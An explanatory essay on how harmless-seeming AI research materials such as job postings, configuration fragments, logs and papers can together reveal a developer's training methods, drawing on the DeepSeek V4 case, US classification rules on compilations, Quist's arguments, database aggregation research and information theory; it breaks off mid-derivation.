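# How low-sensitivity AI research material can reveal training methods when combined

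## The problem: harmless items that add up

Companies that build artificial intelligence keep many of their training methods secret. They also publish papers, release code, advertise jobs and produce routine paperwork. Most of these items reveal little on their own, but several together can reveal much more, sometimes including how a company trains its best models. Governments have long had the same problem with their own secrets, which they call compilation, aggregation or mosaic.

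### A model guessed from its traces

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, gave outsiders a good chance to try this in early 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026), developers reading the company's public code in January found references to an unknown "MODEL1". The name appeared next to "V32", DeepSeek's label for its existing V3.2 model, in a library that speeds up attention, the step in which a model weighs the words of a text against one another. The code stored intermediate results and supported low-precision numbers differently for the two models, which suggested that MODEL1 had a separate design. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, put the number of mentions at 28.

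DeepSeek's researchers had also just published two papers. One described mHC, a way of keeping signals stable as they pass through a network's many layers. The other described Engram, a memory module that looks up fixed facts instead of recomputing them each time. Some developers guessed that both would go into the next flagship model.

*DeepSeek's Next Move*, written for the newsletter Recode China AI shortly before the expected release of DeepSeek's V4 model, combined the papers, the code changes and press reports into a sketch of the model. In this sketch, V4 kept DeepSeek's existing sparse attention, which reads only the most relevant parts of a long text, and added mHC and Engram. The article also cited a change in one internal dimension from 576 to 512 in the new code as a sign that DeepSeek was preparing for a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

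DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), shows that the newsletter's guess was partly right. V4 uses mHC, its attention heads have a dimension of 512, and the older sparse attention is still used inside one of two new attention mechanisms. The newsletter did not predict the heavy compression that those mechanisms apply, or the change to a different optimiser, Muon. It had also expected Engram, which DeepSeek does not list among the upgrades. The newsletter had reported references to Engram throughout the code, which looks like firmer evidence than anything it offered for mHC.

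The forecast exposed no secrets, since DeepSeek had chosen to publish every ingredient and the forecast named components without the settings needed to build the model. Readers could learn from the mHC paper that the technique existed and from the code that a new model was coming, but neither source stated what the outsiders wanted to know, which was whether the new model used the technique. For a more secretive company, that might have been the one fact worth hiding. A sensitive link between items that are not sensitive themselves is called an association.

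### What a developer has to protect

An AI developer's best-known secret is its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion of them. Because weights are a digital file, a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch who copies them. The knowledge of how to produce such a file is harder to protect.

Part of that knowledge is the training recipe, the specific combination of architecture, data, settings and procedure that a developer uses to train a model. DeepSeek, for example, reports that it trained the smaller V4 model on 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It used the Muon optimiser to adjust most of the weights and an older optimiser, AdamW, to adjust the rest. The learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, rose over the first 2,000 steps to 0.00027, stayed there for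 most of the run and then fell to a tenth of that. Training began with passages of about 4,000 tokens and worked up to passages of a million.

Training also became unstable at times, and DeepSeek's engineers found two remedies. One uses a slightly outdated copy of the model's weights to choose which of its specialised parts will handle each token. The other, which is simpler, keeps certain internal values within a fixed range, in one case from -10 to 10. DeepSeek says it has no full theoretical explanation for why either works. A rival could copy the simpler remedy from a line or two of a configuration file, without going through the failed runs that led DeepSeek to it.

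The wider term for such knowledge, "algorithmic insights", comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its July report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems in efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or a similar respect. The definition covers discoveries about training a model, refining it after its main training, and running the finished model cheaply or well. It excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes what the whole field already knows, unless a developer has packaged that knowledge into its own implementation.

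Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. At that average rate, a developer that had fallen behind and acquired a year's worth of insights could reach the same result with roughly a third of the computing, provided it had the data and engineers to apply them.

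Unlike weights, which can be kept in one place, insights generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it. Researchers keep copies of code and notebooks on their own machines. They argue about results in chat and email, leave abandoned experiments in old repositories, and describe their work in conference drafts and grant applications. Much of what they know is never written down, and they take it with them when they change jobs.

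### Properties that decide how an insight leaks

Insights can leak in different ways, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe these differences using six properties. The properties are meant to help judge how hard an insight is to protect and how attractive it is to a thief, but each is also relevant to what someone could piece together from scattered material.

Some insights fit into a few sentences of conversation, while others need tens of thousands of lines of code. The small ones are harder to guard because one person can memorise them. But a large method leaves traces in many places, so an outsider who could never copy all of it may still recover its outline.

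Access means how many people must know the insight to do their jobs. A small team can keep some techniques to itself, but it must share many others with engineers and IT staff before anyone can apply them. Each additional group writes its own tickets, logs and messages, often without knowing that these relate to something secret.

The medium is the form in which an insight exists. One training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and a thief would try to steal each in a different way. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to match particular safeguards to particular kinds of insight. Because one method can exist in several forms, several departments may also each hold a trace of it and judge its sensitivity separately.

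Observability is how well outsiders can detect an insight from a system's behaviour. Published test results, outputs and response times may reveal part of a model's architecture, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. When the behaviour does reveal something, outsiders can form a hypothesis, and even documents that reveal little on their own then help confirm it or rule it out.

The two remaining properties affect an insight's value more than its security. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware or tasks, and a method that works almost anywhere is worth a long search. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before the field moves on or someone else discovers it independently. A person assembling fragments has to finish within that time for the result to be useful. The guesses about V4, for example, were valuable only until DeepSeek published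 its report.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size. According to participants in their workshop, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough that someone could have leaked it in a casual conversation at a party. A developer therefore cannot rely on guarding a few large and obvious secrets.

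### Why one-by-one ratings miss combinations

The usual defence is to sort information by sensitivity. An asset is anything a developer holds or publishes that carries information about its work, from source code to a job posting. A tier is a protection level the developer assigns to an asset, with rules for handling it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels and include formal labels from the third level up, giving "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted" as examples. The label reflects how much harm disclosure would do, and it determines where the asset may be stored, who approves access and what the company logs.

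Such a scheme works well for a document that reveals a method by itself, but less well for a fragment, an asset that reveals little about a protected method on its own. Whether an asset is a fragment depends on the method. The line of settings that limits values to between minus 10 and 10 fully discloses that remedy, but it is only a fragment of the recipe that includes it.

A compilation is a collection of existing items. Under the executive order that governs US secrets, officials may classify a compilation even if no item in it is classified. The mosaic effect is the gain in what a reader can infer by reading separate fragments together. Some compilations have almost no mosaic effect, such as a folder of canteen menus. The oil-drilling industry has adopted a related definition from the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems. IADC Lexicon's *Data Aggregation* describes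 combining data from different sources in a way that gives someone new information that is more sensitive than the separate elements, when that person was not cleared to see the whole.

Rating each item carefully is not enough, as a payroll example shows. Suppose one list gives staff numbers and salaries, and another gives staff numbers and names. Neither list reveals what any named person earns, however closely a reviewer studies it, but anyone with both can match the staff numbers and learn everyone's pay. Stricter standards would not prevent this unless the reviewer restricted every list that contains a staff number.

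Companies miss these combinations partly because of how they are organised. Recruiters decide what goes into a job posting, accountants handle invoices and engineers handle logs, so the people who rate each item's sensitivity seldom see one another's material. They also rate items at different times. A paper that gave nothing away in March may reveal a training method in September when combined with code a colleague has since released, and by then nobody remembers the paper. Outsiders also have their own knowledge to add, which no reviewer can fully list.

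### A hypothetical developer and its twelve assets

This section's worked example uses twelve assets, lettered A to L, from a developer that keeps its training recipe secret and rates each asset separately. The example relies on a few technical terms. A number format fixes how many bits a computer uses for each number. Shorter formats make training faster and cheaper but introduce rounding errors that engineers must control. An optimiser is the rule training uses to adjust the weights. Layers are the successive processing stages of a network, evaluations are tests of what a model can do, and data filtering is the removal of poor or unwanted material before training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give number formats, optimisers and filtering methods as examples of areas where algorithmic insights arise.

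| | Asset | Who handles it, and who sees it | What it shows alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Job posting naming a number format | Recruiters; public | The developer wants engineers who know the format |
| B | Paper on an optimiser at small scale | Researchers; public | The optimiser's results on small models |
| C | Configuration fragment | Engineers; internal | A few settings, without their context |
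| D | Error log with layer names | Engineers; internal | A job failed, and some parts of a network have names |
| E | Data vendor's invoice | Accounts staff; internal and vendor | The developer bought data |
| F | Job posting for subject experts | Recruiters; public | The developer wants specialists in certain fields |
| G | List of evaluation names | Testing staff; internal | Which tests the developer has in use |
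| H | Blog post on data filtering | Communications staff; public | A general approach to cleaning data |
| I | Storage support ticket | IT staff; internal and supplier | A storage system had a problem |
| J | Maintenance calendar | Operations staff; internal | When machines will be out of service |
| K | Open-source utility | Engineers; public | A general-purpose tool |
| L | Public model documentation | Product staff; public | What the developer has chosen to disclose about a model |

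Real job postings are often as specific as these. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, point out that AI companies guard their strategies but leave their hiring pages public. One posting for a camera software engineer suggested plans for a device with a camera. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, explain that companies can hardly avoid revealing such details, because to hire the right people they have to name the skills they need. One ByteDance posting asked for experience with software made for Nvidia chips, and another favoured applicants who knew the Chinese alternatives Ascend and Cambricon. Wu and colleagues conclude that ByteDance uses Nvidia chips to run its models and is exploring domestic ones. They add that the postings do not show how far Chinese companies have come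 towards independence from Western chips, which would require figures on how much computing power the companies have and how they use it. Fragments of information like these typically narrow the possibilities but leave the important quantity unknown.

A reviewer who rates the twelve assets one at a time makes twelve judgements, and could reasonably put every asset in the lowest tier. But the same assets form 4,083 groups of two or more, including 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Most of these groups may well reveal nothing beyond what their members reveal individually. The reviewer cannot tell from the twelve ratings which groups reveal more.

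## The US government's rule on compilations and the dispute over it

Since at least 1950, American officials have struggled with items of information that are harmless alone but sensitive when combined. They have tried both classifying a key item in the group and classifying the whole collection while leaving the individual items as they are. The current US rule lets officials classify a collection. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, argued in 1991 that they should protect individual items instead.

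### What section 1.7(e) allows

The rule comes from Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which covers most US government secrets apart from nuclear weapons information. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compiled information "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and is not already revealed by the individual items.

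In the payroll example, neither list connects a name with a salary, so the connection would count as additional. An alphabetical index of published report titles would normally fail the test, because sorting makes titles easier to find but adds no new information.

The general standards are stricter. Only an official with formal classification authority can classify information. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons, intelligence, and scientific or economic matters related to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, it stays unclassified. Suspecting that some items might reveal something together is therefore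 not enough, because the official has to identify both the link and the harm.

The order does not normally cover an AI developer's papers and logs, because the government neither owns nor controls them. Companies usually keep information secret to stay ahead of rivals, but this is not a ground for classification, and Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition. A developer can adopt the rule's tests and procedures, but they would not have the legal force they have under the order.

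*Classified National Security Information* (2010), a regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedures. Officials make an "original" decision when they first declare something secret, and a "derivative" one when they apply an existing decision to a new document. For derivative decisions, they often use a classification guide, which lists the elements of a subject that need protection and the level for each. Classifying a compilation counts as derivative, so an employee without original authority may do it if existing guidance covers the case. If the compilation reveals a new aspect that meets the criteria for classification, the employee must refer it to someone with original authority.

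Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, reports 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones. Officials have published no government-wide figures since, because agencies' data were too poor. Though the numbers are rough, very few decisions probably reach the people who, under the regulation, judge unfamiliar combinations.

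### The rule in late 2026

The paragraph on compilations is older than Obama's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010) lists the presidential orders on secrecy since 1940, and the one before Obama's is George W. Bush's, signed in 2003. The Federation of American Scientists quoted a passage from Bush's order in an article about the Navy, and the passage has the same wording as today's section 1.7(e).

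That wording still applied in the second half of 2026. The regulation's paragraph on compilations was in force in July, and in August the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of Part* still gave Obama's order as the regulation's basis. In March, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, announced guidance on using AI tools with government secrets. Its notice lists the order and the regulation as the governing rules (ISOO, 2026).

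President Trump does not appear to have replaced Obama's order as of late November 2026, though reform has been under discussion. A presidential order of March 2025 led agencies to check whether their policies caused over-classification, which means protecting information whose release would do too little harm to justify the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) reported on its own review that June. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes work on over-classification and structural reform but mentions no new order.

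### Quist's case for protecting the pieces

Quist wrote *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) for the Department of Energy while an earlier order, signed by Ronald Reagan in 1982, was in force. That order let officials consider the damage information could cause "in the context of other information", and some of them read the phrase as permission to classify compilations.

Quist argues that anyone who can obtain unclassified items one at a time can also combine them, so classifying the government's own compilation costs money without keeping the result from an adversary. It also weakens the credibility of the whole classification system when officials put a secrecy label on something they plainly cannot protect.

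Quist defines a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing material from many sources in one document, and judges it by whether the compiler has added anything of substance. A clerk can draw a township map of land ownership from public records, or work out a table of road distances from published maps, without adding new facts. But compiling a technical handbook takes an expert to select the reliable figures.

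Quist would classify an expert's compilation if the judgement the expert adds is secret, either by itself or in combination with the existing material. Suppose an engineer collects forty published papers on optimisers and marks the three methods that the company uses. The papers remain public, but the engineer's marks add a secret to the collection.

Quist proposes that a collection without added substance is unclassified if every item in it, including the item's context, is unclassified. This rule follows from what some classifiers call the keystone principle. In the Department of Energy's version, officials must not divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares this to cutting a secret photograph into puzzle pieces, where at least one key piece must stay secret or anyone could reassemble the picture. The Atomic Energy Commission, the department's forerunner,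 told its classifiers in 1958 that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified", and that some of the data in any classified area must therefore be classified.

Unclassified items sometimes reveal a secret when combined. Quist thinks this usually means that the officials who wrote the classification guidance missed an inference an expert could draw, and that they should correct the guidance and classify one or more of the items. For example, the Defense Department had classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists revealed trends in secret research. Quist argues that if the trends need protection, so do the titles, since an adversary could collect them separately.

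Quist says that to rate items correctly, a reviewer must assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related unclassified information. This is far more demanding than judging what a document reveals alone. In the twelve-asset example, a reviewer of the configuration fragment would have to know the job postings, the optimiser paper and everything relevant that other companies have published, and would have to review the fragment again whenever something new came out. Quist's rule makes compilations easy to rate only because reviewers have already considered the combinations when rating each item.

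### Association as a separate ground

A component may be unclassified while its use in a particular secret project is classified. Quist accepts that officials may classify such an association, but distinguishes this from classifying a compilation. Quist's rule for compilations applies only when no sensitive association is present, which is why it includes each item's context.

If DeepSeek had been more secretive, the use of the mHC technique in V4 would have been such an association. An internal plan for the model that mentioned the technique would reveal the association by itself, whether or not it was in a folder with the public mHC paper.

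The association test in section 1.7(e) is therefore closer to Quist's position than the phrase "classification by compilation" suggests. Under the order, officials cannot classify a collection merely because it is large or took effort to gather. They have to find an additional association or relationship, and Quist had already accepted association as a reason for secrecy. The disagreement is over what to classify. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify the collection and leave each item unclassified, while the keystone principle would require them to classify at least one of the items that reveal the link.

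### The sum of zeros

Quist also makes an arithmetical argument. The three US classification levels correspond to increasing damage from disclosure. On an arbitrary scale, Quist assigns 1 unit of damage to a Confidential item, 100 to a Secret one and 10,000 to a Top Secret one. An unclassified item causes no damage by definition, so its value is 0. Any number of zeros adds up to 0, so Quist concludes that a compilation of unclassified items should stay unclassified.

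On the same scale, a collection of 100 different Confidential items would do 100 units of damage, enough to make it Secret. The items must be different because 100 codes that open the same computer system do little more harm than one. Quist finds this reasoning sound in theory but recommends against using it. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then know Secret information without breaking any rule. The security department would have to raise the employee's clearance or punish whoever supplied the second report.

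The sum-of-zeros argument holds only if the harm from releasing a group of items equals the total of the harms from releasing each one alone. The payroll lists are a counterexample if a reviewer rates each list alone, because each rates 0 but together they expose everyone's pay. Quist could answer that one of the lists should not have been rated 0, since the reviewer should have assumed that a reader already had the other. But this does not settle which list to protect. While both are confidential, the company can safely release either one, but the other then becomes sensitive. The company needs a rule that allows it to release either list but not both, and a single number for each list cannot express that rule.

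Quist admits in a footnote that the arithmetic may fail when officials weigh the risks of release against the benefits. The risks of several releases may add up while the benefits overlap. Suppose a developer is considering ten blog posts, each with a risk of 1, and any one of them would attract the same job applicants, a benefit of 3. Each post looks worthwhile on its own, but publishing all ten carries a risk of 10 for the same benefit of 3.

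Quist also makes a weaker argument, that the government cannot classify a collection of unclassified papers because it does not control them in the sense that Reagan's order required, since staff leave them unmarked and outside secure storage. But the order applied to information that the government owned, produced or controlled. Meeting any one of these conditions was enough, as it is under Obama's order, and the government can own a document without keeping it in secure storage.

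### Effort as a reason for secrecy

Collections that take a great deal of work to assemble may be an exception. Officials already classify some scientific data that an adversary could produce by well-known methods, because publishing the data would save the adversary work. They normally do so only when the amount of work saved is substantial, and Quist mentions a Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years. By the same logic, officials might classify a compilation of unclassified items if it took substantial effort to produce and an adversary would need about as much effort to reproduce it.

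Quist rejects this exception because producing scientific data takes expertise, even when the method is well known, while the compilations in question take only patience. If a compilation did require expertise, officials could classify it for the substance the expert added. Quist finds support in copyright law, where most US appeals courts protect a compiler's original selection or arrangement of facts, such as the choice of companies for a stock index, but not the labour of gathering them. A minority of decisions did protect the labour, mainly to stop competitors from taking unfair advantage of someone else's work.

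This distinction works well for road distances but less well for AI research. Someone who connects a number format in a job posting with a setting in a configuration fragment has to know what both mean and which of the many other settings to ignore. If a developer's own engineer writes up the connection, Quist's rules let the company protect that analysis as an expert's compilation, but they don't let it protect the unsorted files just because a rival would need months to make sense of them. Yet a delay of some months can be useful when a training method is valuable only until the field catches up. Quist would reply that the company should then restrict one of the revealing files.

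### The case for protecting the collection

The Defense Department took a different view. Under its 1982 regulation, officials should not normally classify a compilation of unclassified items, but could do so in unusual circumstances if the combination provided an "added factor" that justified it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance was similar and gave two examples of such a factor: that the information is complete for its purpose, and that it represents an official evaluation.

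Completeness is a good example because no single item on a list shows that the list is complete. A reader who knows ten of a developer's safety tests, and knows that those ten are the complete list, can tell which tests the developer does not run. Quist could treat the statement that the list is complete as information that the compiler added, but the secret still appears only when someone makes the list.

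This is difficult to turn into a workable rule. A later book chapter by Quist, also called *Classification of Compilations of Information*, describes guidance on equipment for secure communications. Individual inventory reports were unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list of the equipment at a facility was classified. Quist asks whether that means 75, 85, 95 or 99 per cent of the equipment. The chapter also cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is unclear how to treat a list of 23 silos, or of 498.

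Quist adds that an employee who picks the threshold is in effect making an original classification decision, which most employees have no authority to make. The current regulation partly addresses this by sending new aspects to an official who has that authority, but the official still has to decide where to set the threshold.

The Atomic Energy Commission accepted in 1959 that a collection of apparently unclassified data could reveal classified information, and it described two ways this happens. Technical data might be harmless until someone connects them with a particular programme. Production, processing and shipping records might each cover too little material, or too short a period, to matter, but enough of them together could reveal an important total. The commission's remedy was to classify any data that indicated the connection, and enough of the individual records to prevent anyone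 from working out the total.

If any nine of an AI developer's twelve monthly invoices for training data would let a reader estimate the year's total closely, the company has to restrict at least four of them. It may choose any four, even if their contents are no different from those of the eight it leaves in the lowest tier. The commission insisted that this was not over-classification, because classifiers should consider both a record's own content and what it reveals when combined with other information.

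Quist counts the 1959 guidance as support for protecting individual items, which is correct as far as the remedy goes. But the guidance also supports the Defense Department's main point, that a total can be sensitive when no single record is. The commission had also protected collections. In a 1950 letter, it told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to files of documents classified Secret or lower if a reader could combine their contents into an accurate estimate of Top Secret information. Quist considers that instruction improper.

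Quist suspects that the Defense Department needed its theory partly because it classified every paragraph of a document separately, and someone who rates paragraphs in isolation can easily miss a connection between them. The Department of Energy did not do this for its nuclear secrets, in part because the meaning of a paragraph depends on the ones around it. Quist calls this explanation an oversimplification, but it has become more relevant since. Obama's order requires every agency to mark the separate portions of a classified document, and under the regulation each mark reflects only the portion it is attached to. An AI company that labels its files one at a time can miss connections between them in the same way.

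The Coolidge Committee had criticised the department's practice much earlier, in November 1956. The Secretary of Defense had set up the committee to examine secrecy in the department. C. A. Coolidge, a former assistant secretary, led it, and the other members were four retired senior officers, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The committee cited the classification of compilations of unclassified data as an example of the department's "attempt to do the impossible", to keep information secret when it could no longer be withheld. The members' service in the department and the armed forces makes their criticism harder to dismiss than an outsider's. The criticism applies most strongly to items already outside the government's control.

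On 21 July 2008 the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions on classification guides. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each of them told classifiers to consider classification by compilation because the Navy had so much data on its networks and websites. The federation warned that the policy was disputed and open to misuse, since it relies even more on subjective judgement than ordinary classification does. Courts have sometimes accepted the government's reasoning about compilations and sometimes ordered agencies to release the material.

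The volume of data matters because an unclassified document on an internal network may never have been public. Quist's argument assumes that an adversary can gather the items separately, but this may be slow and risky if they sit in thousands of folders behind a login. An index or archive that holds them all would let an intruder take everything at once, so protecting it does keep something from the adversary. This doesn't apply to a public website, where anyone can save the pages and build the collection elsewhere.

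### What each view means for an AI developer

Suppose the company wants to keep secret which parts of an unreleased model use a certain number format, but three of the twelve assets together reveal this: the job posting that names the format (A), the configuration fragment (C) and the error log with layer names (D).

Following Quist, the company would look for a key piece. The posting is a poor candidate because it is already public, and taking it down would not remove the copies. US officials face a similar limit. Under Obama's order, they may reclassify information that they have properly declassified and released only if they can recover it without drawing undue attention, among other conditions. That leaves the configuration fragment and the log. The company could move the fragment to a higher tier, or it could have its software write neutral codes in the log instead of meaningful layer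 names. Either step would break the combination, even if a thief copied the files one by one over several months. However, engineers who use the restricted file every day would have to work under stricter rules, although the file contains nothing remarkable.

If the company followed the Defense Department's approach, it would leave all three assets where they are and restrict any place that brings them together, such as a project folder, a search index or a report on the failed job. Daily work would continue much as before. But the protection would work only if the fragment and the log were normally kept in different places and open to different people. An engineer with access to both could combine them without opening the restricted folder.

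Protecting a key piece is therefore safer when the company knows which combination it is worried about and the remaining pieces are public or widely available inside the company. Protecting the collection is more useful when all the items are internal and the company cannot list the dangerous combinations in advance, because a large archive may contain many that nobody has noticed. A developer could also do both, for example by disguising the layer names in its logs and limiting who can search all the logs at once.

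### Trade secrets made of public parts

US trade secret law gives companies a counterpart to the classified compilation. Quist relies on *Imperial Chemical Industries v. National Distillers*, a 1965 case in which a federal appeals court held that a trade secret can exist in a combination of features and components "each of which, by itself, is in the public domain". Their unified process, design and operation must form a unique combination that gives its owner a competitive advantage and is a protectable secret.

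Quist gives the example of common shop practices, which are techniques widely known in an industry. A series of them becomes a trade secret only if the combination is unique, which Quist takes to mean that someone contributed a substantive insight in combining them. Quist therefore sees no conflict between trade secret law and the rule for compilations, since both protect what an expert adds but not a list compiled by a clerk.

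In trade secret cases, courts consider the effort that goes into creative research and development, but not the work of rearranging material that was already public. A 1977 decision by the US Comptroller General implied that substantial effort in developing a series of common practices into a process could make the combination a trade secret, but Quist found little case law to support that.

A training recipe could meet these conditions even if every technique in it came from a published paper. A developer might combine a public optimiser, number format and data-filtering method, and find the settings that make them work together only after many failed runs. To claim the result as a trade secret, the developer would have to show that the parts operate as one process, that the combination is not standard practice and that it gives the company an advantage. The claim would be much weaker if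 it covered only the three techniques and not the settings. DeepSeek could not claim the published parts of V4's recipe as a trade secret, because they are no longer secret.

Trade secret law also differs from classification in what it prevents. It gives a company a remedy against people who steal the combination or break a promise to keep it confidential, but not against a rival who works it out by fair means. A competitor could normally reconstruct the recipe from the company's own papers and job postings without breaking the law.

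## Measuring what a combination reveals

Computer scientists who designed databases for the US military in the 1980s and 1990s had to be more exact about compilations than classification officers, who can debate them case by case. Their software had to control which records users with different clearances could see. They first separated problems that officials had treated as one, then tried to quantify how much a combination reveals.

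### Aggregation by quantity

*NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes two kinds of aggregation that Dorothy Denning identified in 1987. In the first, which Thomas Hinke called cardinal aggregation, the records are all of one type and the danger comes from having many of them. *Aggregation and Inference* (Lunt, 1989) gives the example of an intelligence agency whose phone book is classified although the individual entries are not. The second, data association, covers sensitive links, such as the one between names and salaries.

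Lunt (1990), in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, gives the example of the number 17.3, which nobody would classify on its own, although officials might well classify the fact that it is the yield of an anti-matter weapon. Similarly, DeepSeek's peak learning rate of 0.00027 would be useless to a rival who found the number without the name of the setting or the model.

Links have a fairly simple remedy. Denning and Lunt both proposed keeping names in one table, salaries in another, and the pairs that connect them in a third, restricted table. Users without clearance can still look up any name or salary. Ashby and colleagues found no comparable remedy for quantity, and report that some researchers considered rules about quantity fundamentally unsound.

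Part of the difficulty is that rules about quantity rarely state what they protect. At a workshop in 1991, Vicky Ashby described Army guides that classified groups of more than five records as secret but left smaller groups unclassified. According to the discussion summary in the workshop's papers, *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (ed. Burns, 1993), some participants objected that the real secret was what a reader could infer from the group of records, not the group itself.

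The phone book raises the same question. The agency might want to hide its total number of staff, the size of each department or the identity of a few special employees. A stolen page could expose one of those employees without revealing the total. *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) argues that it should be possible to name the specific secrets in a database and protect those against excessive disclosure.

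The number of storage support tickets that an outsider could safely see depends on which secret the hypothetical AI developer is protecting. A single ticket may identify the supplier, but working out how fast the company's storage is growing would probably take months of tickets. Ashby and colleagues describe a similar case with network failures. Knowing about one or two broken circuits helps an attacker little, but someone who knows about all of them may find a single remaining connection whose loss would bring the network down.

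### Inference across different items

Inference means deducing restricted information from information one is allowed to see. Ashby and colleagues treat inference as the underlying weakness and aggregation rules as one way to reduce it. In a paper in Burns's collection, Garvey, Lunt and Stickel show that removing the obvious link between two items is often not enough to prevent inference.

In their example, a designer has split the payroll into three tables in this way. Then someone adds each employee's start date, which is not sensitive, to the salary table. Colleagues often know when a person joined, so they can look up that date and find the salary, or narrow it to a few possibilities if several people started that day. Putting the date in the table of names would have avoided the problem.

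In the same collection, Al-Eifan and Lin repeat Lunt's warning that separate lists of names and salaries reveal who earns what if someone sorts both in the same order. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a US National Security Agency article, describes a database with a cover story that gives an organisation's specialty as "Language" when the confidential entry is "Russian Language". The database also releases the organisation's real phone number, which a user without clearance can combine with other tables to infer the specialty.

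In an AI company, timestamps could link files that reveal little separately. Suppose a configuration fragment does not name its model, and an error log contains layer names but no settings. If both files were written in the same minute, a reader can guess that they come from the same training run. The engineers who checked the two files for secrets would have had no particular reason to look at the timestamps.

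Many database researchers simplified the problem by assuming that users know only what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues concede that a real adversary would also use specialist knowledge and common sense. Lipton and Wong (1984) had already warned that experts on a population may recognise dependencies in the data that others don't know about. A rival's engineer reading an error log has similar expertise, and may recognise a published technique from a layer name that means nothing to the IT staff.

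### Mutual information

An inference can do harm without being certain. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel describe a database in which an aircraft's destination is sensitive but its range, payload and departure airfield are less so. Together these details may greatly narrow the list of possible airports. Suppose there are 64 airports, all equally likely, and the aircraft's range rules out 48 of them. The reader still does not know the destination, but has only 16 airports left to check.

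Information theory measures this progress in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one airport from 64 takes six such questions, so the reader starts with six bits of uncertainty. The range narrows the list to 16 airports, which leaves four bits of uncertainty, so it provided two bits of information.

In symbols, H(S) stands for the uncertainty about a secret S, which is called its entropy. It depends on the probability p(s) of each value that S could take:

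H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

For N equally likely values, this is simply log₂ N. H(S|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen an item X. The mutual information between S and X is the difference:

I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

The mutual information between the secret S and X is zero if X reveals nothing about S, and it equals H(S), the entropy of S, if X always determines S. Because it is an average over the values of X, it can be low even when one particular value reveals the secret, as long as most values reveal almost nothing.

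Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure of this kind for databases in 1986. As Ashby and colleagues describe it, the measure scores the reduction in uncertainty from 0, where a reader can infer nothing, to 1, where the reader can infer the secret completely. Designers could then treat a leak as a matter of degree. In Burns's collection, Jajodia gives the example of a table showing how much fuel each plane needs. The amount of fuel reveals something about the destination, but if many destinations need the same amount, accepting the small leak may be better than obtaining Secret clearances for everyone who fuels planes.

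Denning and Morgenstern also pointed out two serious drawbacks. The remaining uncertainty is difficult, perhaps impossible, to calculate, and the measure ignores how much work an inference takes. It treats most encrypted messages as fully readable because someone could in principle try every key, although nobody could do so in practice. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel concluded that the early entropy-based work was appealing in theory but had "proven impractical to implement". No developer is likely to calculate the mutual information between its job postings and its training recipe, but simple cases show how fragments combine.

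### Shares and copies

Cryptographers can split a secret into two parts so that neither reveals anything on its own, a technique called secret sharing. Let S be the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an unreleased model uses a certain technique, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a rival considers both answers equally likely. The developer tosses a fair coin and records the result, 0 or 1, as A. It chooses a second digit, B, to match A if S is 0 and differ from A if S is 1.

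| Secret S | Coin toss A | Second digit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. A rival who sees only that A is 0 can't tell whether the first row or the third applies, and S is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the rival has learned nothing about S. The same is true of seeing only B. But anyone who has both digits can find S by checking whether they match. In symbols, I(S;A) = 0 and I(S;B) = 0, but I(S;A,B) = 1 bit, which is the whole secret. Quist's argument that zeros can only add up to zero therefore does not hold for information.

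The missing bit is in what B adds for a reader who already has A:

I(S;A,B) = I(S;A) + I(S;B|A)

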